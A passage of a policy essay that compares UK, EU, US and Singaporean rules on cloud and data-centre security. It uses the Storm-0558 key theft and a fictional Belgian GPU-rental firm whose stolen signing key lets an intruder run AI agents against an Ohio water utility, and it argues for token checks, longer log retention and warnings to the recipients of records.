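| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (not yet law) | Cloud companies, larger data centres, managed IT services | 24 hours, then 72 | Regulators can inspect | £17 million or 4% of turnover | Rented machines; hosted models unclear |
| UK critical third parties | Nine named suppliers | Prompt reports of major incidents | Information demands, expert reviews | Censure or a ban, no fines | Only services to finance |
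| EU: NIS2 | Medium and large cloud companies and data centres | 24 hours, 72 hours, one month | Routine for large firms | €10 million or 2% of turnover for large firms | Rented machines, probably hosted models |
| EU: DORA | Financial firms and 19 named suppliers | Financial firms: 4 hours after judging an incident major, and 24 after noticing it | Inspection of suppliers | Up to 0.5% of a year's turnover for suppliers that don't cooperate | Only services to finance |
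| EU: Cloud and AI Development Act (proposed) | Providers selling to public bodies | Left to other laws | Self-assessment at the lowest level, stricter checks above it | Mainly lost public contracts | Included, but only for public bodies |
| US: CIRCIA (rule not final) | Most large firms in 16 sectors, in the draft | 72 hours; 24 for ransom payments | Questions and subpoenas | Court action | Large providers, whatever they rent out |

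### Supervising the providers

The best argument for designating providers and supervising them is that customers can't check the security they are buying. A bank can compare two clouds on price and speed, but it can't find out how old their signing keys are. The provider also bears only part of the harm from a breach, and much of the rest falls on customers and on people who have never heard of the provider. Nikhil Rathi, who heads Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), warned that when thousands of firms share a supplier, "a single failure can reverberate across the financial system". One good inspection by a supervisor could also replace thousands of questionnaires from individual customers.

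Even a small country can impose such rules on large companies. Singapore passed a law in October 2026 under which about two thirds of its 70 data centres will need a licence. A regulator will be able to fine firms up to 1 million Singapore dollars or 10% of their turnover in Singapore, according to *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules* (Lee, 2026).

Whether supervision works depends on what inspectors ask. Microsoft had planned to retire the key that Storm-0558 later used, so an inspector who asked only about the company's policy might have missed the problem, which the creation date of every key would have revealed. Knowing to ask for those dates takes skilled staff, and providers can pay them more than the government can. In September 2026, CISA had yet to fill hundreds of critical vacancies, according to the headline of Geller (2026), *CISA is on the verge of filling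 hundreds of critical vacancies*. A government that designates 50 providers but can properly inspect only three may give the customers of the other 47 a false sense of safety.

### Relying on contracts

Opponents of new laws can point out that security staff at the State Department, a Microsoft customer, detected the Storm-0558 intrusion before Microsoft did. Large customers can also write stricter contract terms than a legislature would pass. FedRAMP, the programme through which American agencies buy cloud services, has required providers to undergo an independent assessment and to report suspected incidents within an hour. Voluntary standards are easier to revise than laws, and losing a large contract over poor security hurts a provider sooner than a fine would.

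But most customers have no security staff like the State Department's. The web design firm in the earlier example accepts standard terms and won't switch clouds over a clause about token records. When Microsoft made detailed logs free after that intrusion and pressure from the American government, small customers gained something they couldn't have negotiated themselves. Contracts therefore work well for adding protection beyond the minimum but poorly for setting it.

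Independent assessments have limits as well. Microsoft's cloud email for government agencies had passed one under FedRAMP before the intrusion.

### Depending less on a few foreign companies

The European Commission's proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) states that three non-EU companies control over 70% of the European cloud market, and that European providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022. The Commission worries that foreign courts could demand Europeans' data, or that a foreign government's decision could interrupt their services. Supervision offers little protection against either, because an EU fine doesn't release an American company from an American court order. The Commission also wants to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years.

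Domestic providers could also make attribution easier, because police can serve an order on a company in their own country. This advantage has shrunk since August 2026, when EU rules on electronic evidence began allowing a prosecutor in one member state to order a provider in another to hand over data within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency. The rules also apply to foreign companies that offer services in the EU.

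Two groups criticise the proposed EU Cloud and AI Development Act for opposite reasons. In *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*, Peters (2026) presents the objection of CCIA, the trade association that also opposed the American identity checks, that the proposal treats foreign firms unfairly. In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, Irion and Warso (2026) argue that it is more likely to preserve the status quo, partly because it treats dependence on foreign providers as an information security problem. A large foreign company may therefore be able to satisfy the rules and keep the business.

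In June 2026, British MPs voted 255 to 77 against requiring the government to publish a strategy about reliance on foreign technology, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*.

Reducing dependence on foreign cloud providers is a sensible response to sanctions, hostile governments and foreign court orders that last too long. It is a weak defence against intruders, because a new European provider would have to build its identity system from scratch, probably with less money than Microsoft and on the same Nvidia chips.

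### What each duty achieves

Supporters of all three approaches call for some of the same duties. They differ in who should impose them, but a signing key is just as easy to steal whether a law or a contract was supposed to protect it. This is roughly what each duty can do:

| Duty | Trace a customer | Detect a compromised provider | Limit the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Little, except to warn that records may be false | Sometimes, when several customers report the same oddity | Yes, if customers hear quickly |
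| Log retention | Yes, if the logs are sound | Yes, if someone compares them | Little |
| Independent audit | Only by making the logs more credible | Sometimes | Yes, by finding weaknesses early |
| Tested exit plans | No | No | Yes in a long outage, less in a breach |
| Customer checks | Yes, unless the name is false or someone stole the account | No | A little |

Legislators focus most on incident reporting and argue over whether companies should have 24 or 72 hours to report. The choice matters less than that debate suggests, because the deadline runs only from when the company notices the incident. By Microsoft's first estimate, the hacking group Storm-0558 gained access to customers' email on 15 May 2023, and the State Department alerted the company 32 days later. Counted from that alert, a 24-hour deadline would have required a report by day 33, and a 72-hour deadline by day 35.

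Customers need the warning more urgently than regulators do, because customers can replace their keys. Under the British Bill, providers would not have to notify customers until they had filed the full report. Some customers won't believe the notice. In a survey by Exclaimer, which sells email tools, 46% of 1,000 British adults said they had doubted whether a message they received was genuine. This is a vendor's survey and wasn't specifically about breach warnings, but Congressman Bacon had the same doubt about Microsoft's message. Providers could put the notice in the control panel where customers log in, unless the intruder controls the panel too.

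Log retention is the most useful requirement for tracing a customer. EU rules from 2024 make cloud companies keep logs and protect them from tampering for a predefined period, which each company chooses. The American draft would make a company keep relevant data for two years after it reports an incident, but any records deleted before the report would already be lost. Since 2021, a much stricter rule has required American federal agencies to keep most logs from their own systems for 30 months. A general duty to keep logs should distinguish between kinds of log, because a list of the tokens a provider issued reveals far less about customers than a record of their questions to a hosted model.

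Auditors usually work by sampling, which is a poor way to find a single bad key. Suppose a provider has 40 signing keys and one is years overdue for replacement. An auditor who examines ten at random has a 25% chance of finding it. Reading a list of all 40 keys and their ages would take little longer. Audit rules should therefore require auditors to check all of the few things that could expose every customer, and let them sample the rest.

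DORA requires banks to have tested plans for leaving a critical supplier. The EU's Data Act helps other customers leave by limiting the notice a provider can demand to two months and normally giving the provider 30 days to complete the move. From January 2027 providers won't be able to charge for switching. These rules help after a long outage or a political dispute, but three months is too slow for a breach. In a breach the customer first has to cancel its credentials, and then copy its logs before it closes the account.

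None of these infrastructure laws requires cloud providers to check who their customers are, and governments have left such checks to export controls and similar rules. NIS2 does require companies that register internet domain names to collect and verify details of who owns each name, but it doesn't require a similar check on someone renting 500 GPUs. The domain rule would be a reasonable model for larger rentals. Such a check wouldn't show whether the provider's own systems were secure, so it can't replace the other duties.

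### A stolen key near Liège

Meuse Compute is a fictional GPU rental firm in Belgium with 120 staff, 2,000 H100s and revenue of about €27 million a year. It keeps records of issued tokens for 30 days.

| Day | What happens | Duties that apply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | An intruder steals the key that Meuse uses to sign customers' tokens | None, because nobody notices |
| 3 to 20 | He makes tokens in the name of an accountancy firm in Leeds and runs AI agents on Meuse's machines, which break into a water company in Ohio | None, for the same reason |
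| 45 | The water company finds the break-in, and investigators trace it to Meuse, whose logs name the Leeds firm | A report by the water company within 72 hours, once the CIRCIA rule takes effect |
| 60 | The intruder returns, and an engineer sees tokens that Meuse has no record of issuing | Under NIS2, an early warning by day 61 and a fuller notice by day 63 |

On day 45 Meuse believes that its customer, the Leeds accounting firm, has misused its machines, so it suspends the firm and cooperates with the police. Its file on the firm is accurate. On day 60 it learns that someone else could have made the tokens, but its oldest record is now from day 30. It can prove that the new tokens are forged, but it can't check the ones from days 3 to 20, so the accountants can't prove their defence, even though it is plausible.

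Meuse may have complied with every duty that applied to it. Because it is medium-sized, Belgian authorities would normally have inspected it only after signs of trouble. Keeping logs for 30 days could satisfy a rule that lets the company choose the period. The British and European finance regimes don't cover Meuse because it is on neither list. Under the British Bill, the accountants would receive a notice, but only after Meuse had filed its full report. Under the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, Meuse's European machines and ownership would count in its favour, but its stolen key would be as useful to the intruder as an American company's.

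Some people would go further and give ministers emergency powers. In the first half of 2026, the MP Alex Sobel proposed a clause in the UK Parliament, *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), for cases where an AI system running in a data centre contributes to a security breach. Such a power might stop a visible attack, but in this case the agents had finished by day 20 and nobody knew about them until day 45.

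Three additional duties would have changed the outcome, and each would apply whether or not the provider serves banks or public bodies. The first is to check each token against the provider's record of issued tokens, as the Cyber Safety Review Board recommended. With this check, Meuse would have rejected the intruder's first token on day 3, provided he had stolen only the key and couldn't also create false records.

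Meuse should also have to keep those records for at least six months and store fingerprints of them outside the company. It could then have shown on day 60 that the tokens from days 3 to 20 were forged, which would have cleared the accountants but not identified the intruder. If Meuse issues a million tokens a day and each record takes 500 bytes, six months of records fill about 90 gigabytes, which costs around $2 a month to store at ordinary cloud prices. The software and the staff to run it would cost far more, so a government might exempt firms with only a few racks of machines. The British threshold of 1 megawatt would be a workable starting point, and Meuse's chips, at about 2.6 megawatts, would exceed it.

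Finally, a provider that discovers that its logs could have been forged should have to tell everyone who received records from the affected period. None of these regimes expressly requires this. Meuse must report to a Belgian authority on day 61, but the investigators who received the Leeds firm's name on day 45 may still treat it as reliable. Meuse knows who received the records because it answered their requests. It could warn them by day 63, when its fuller notice is due, and tell the accountants at the same time.
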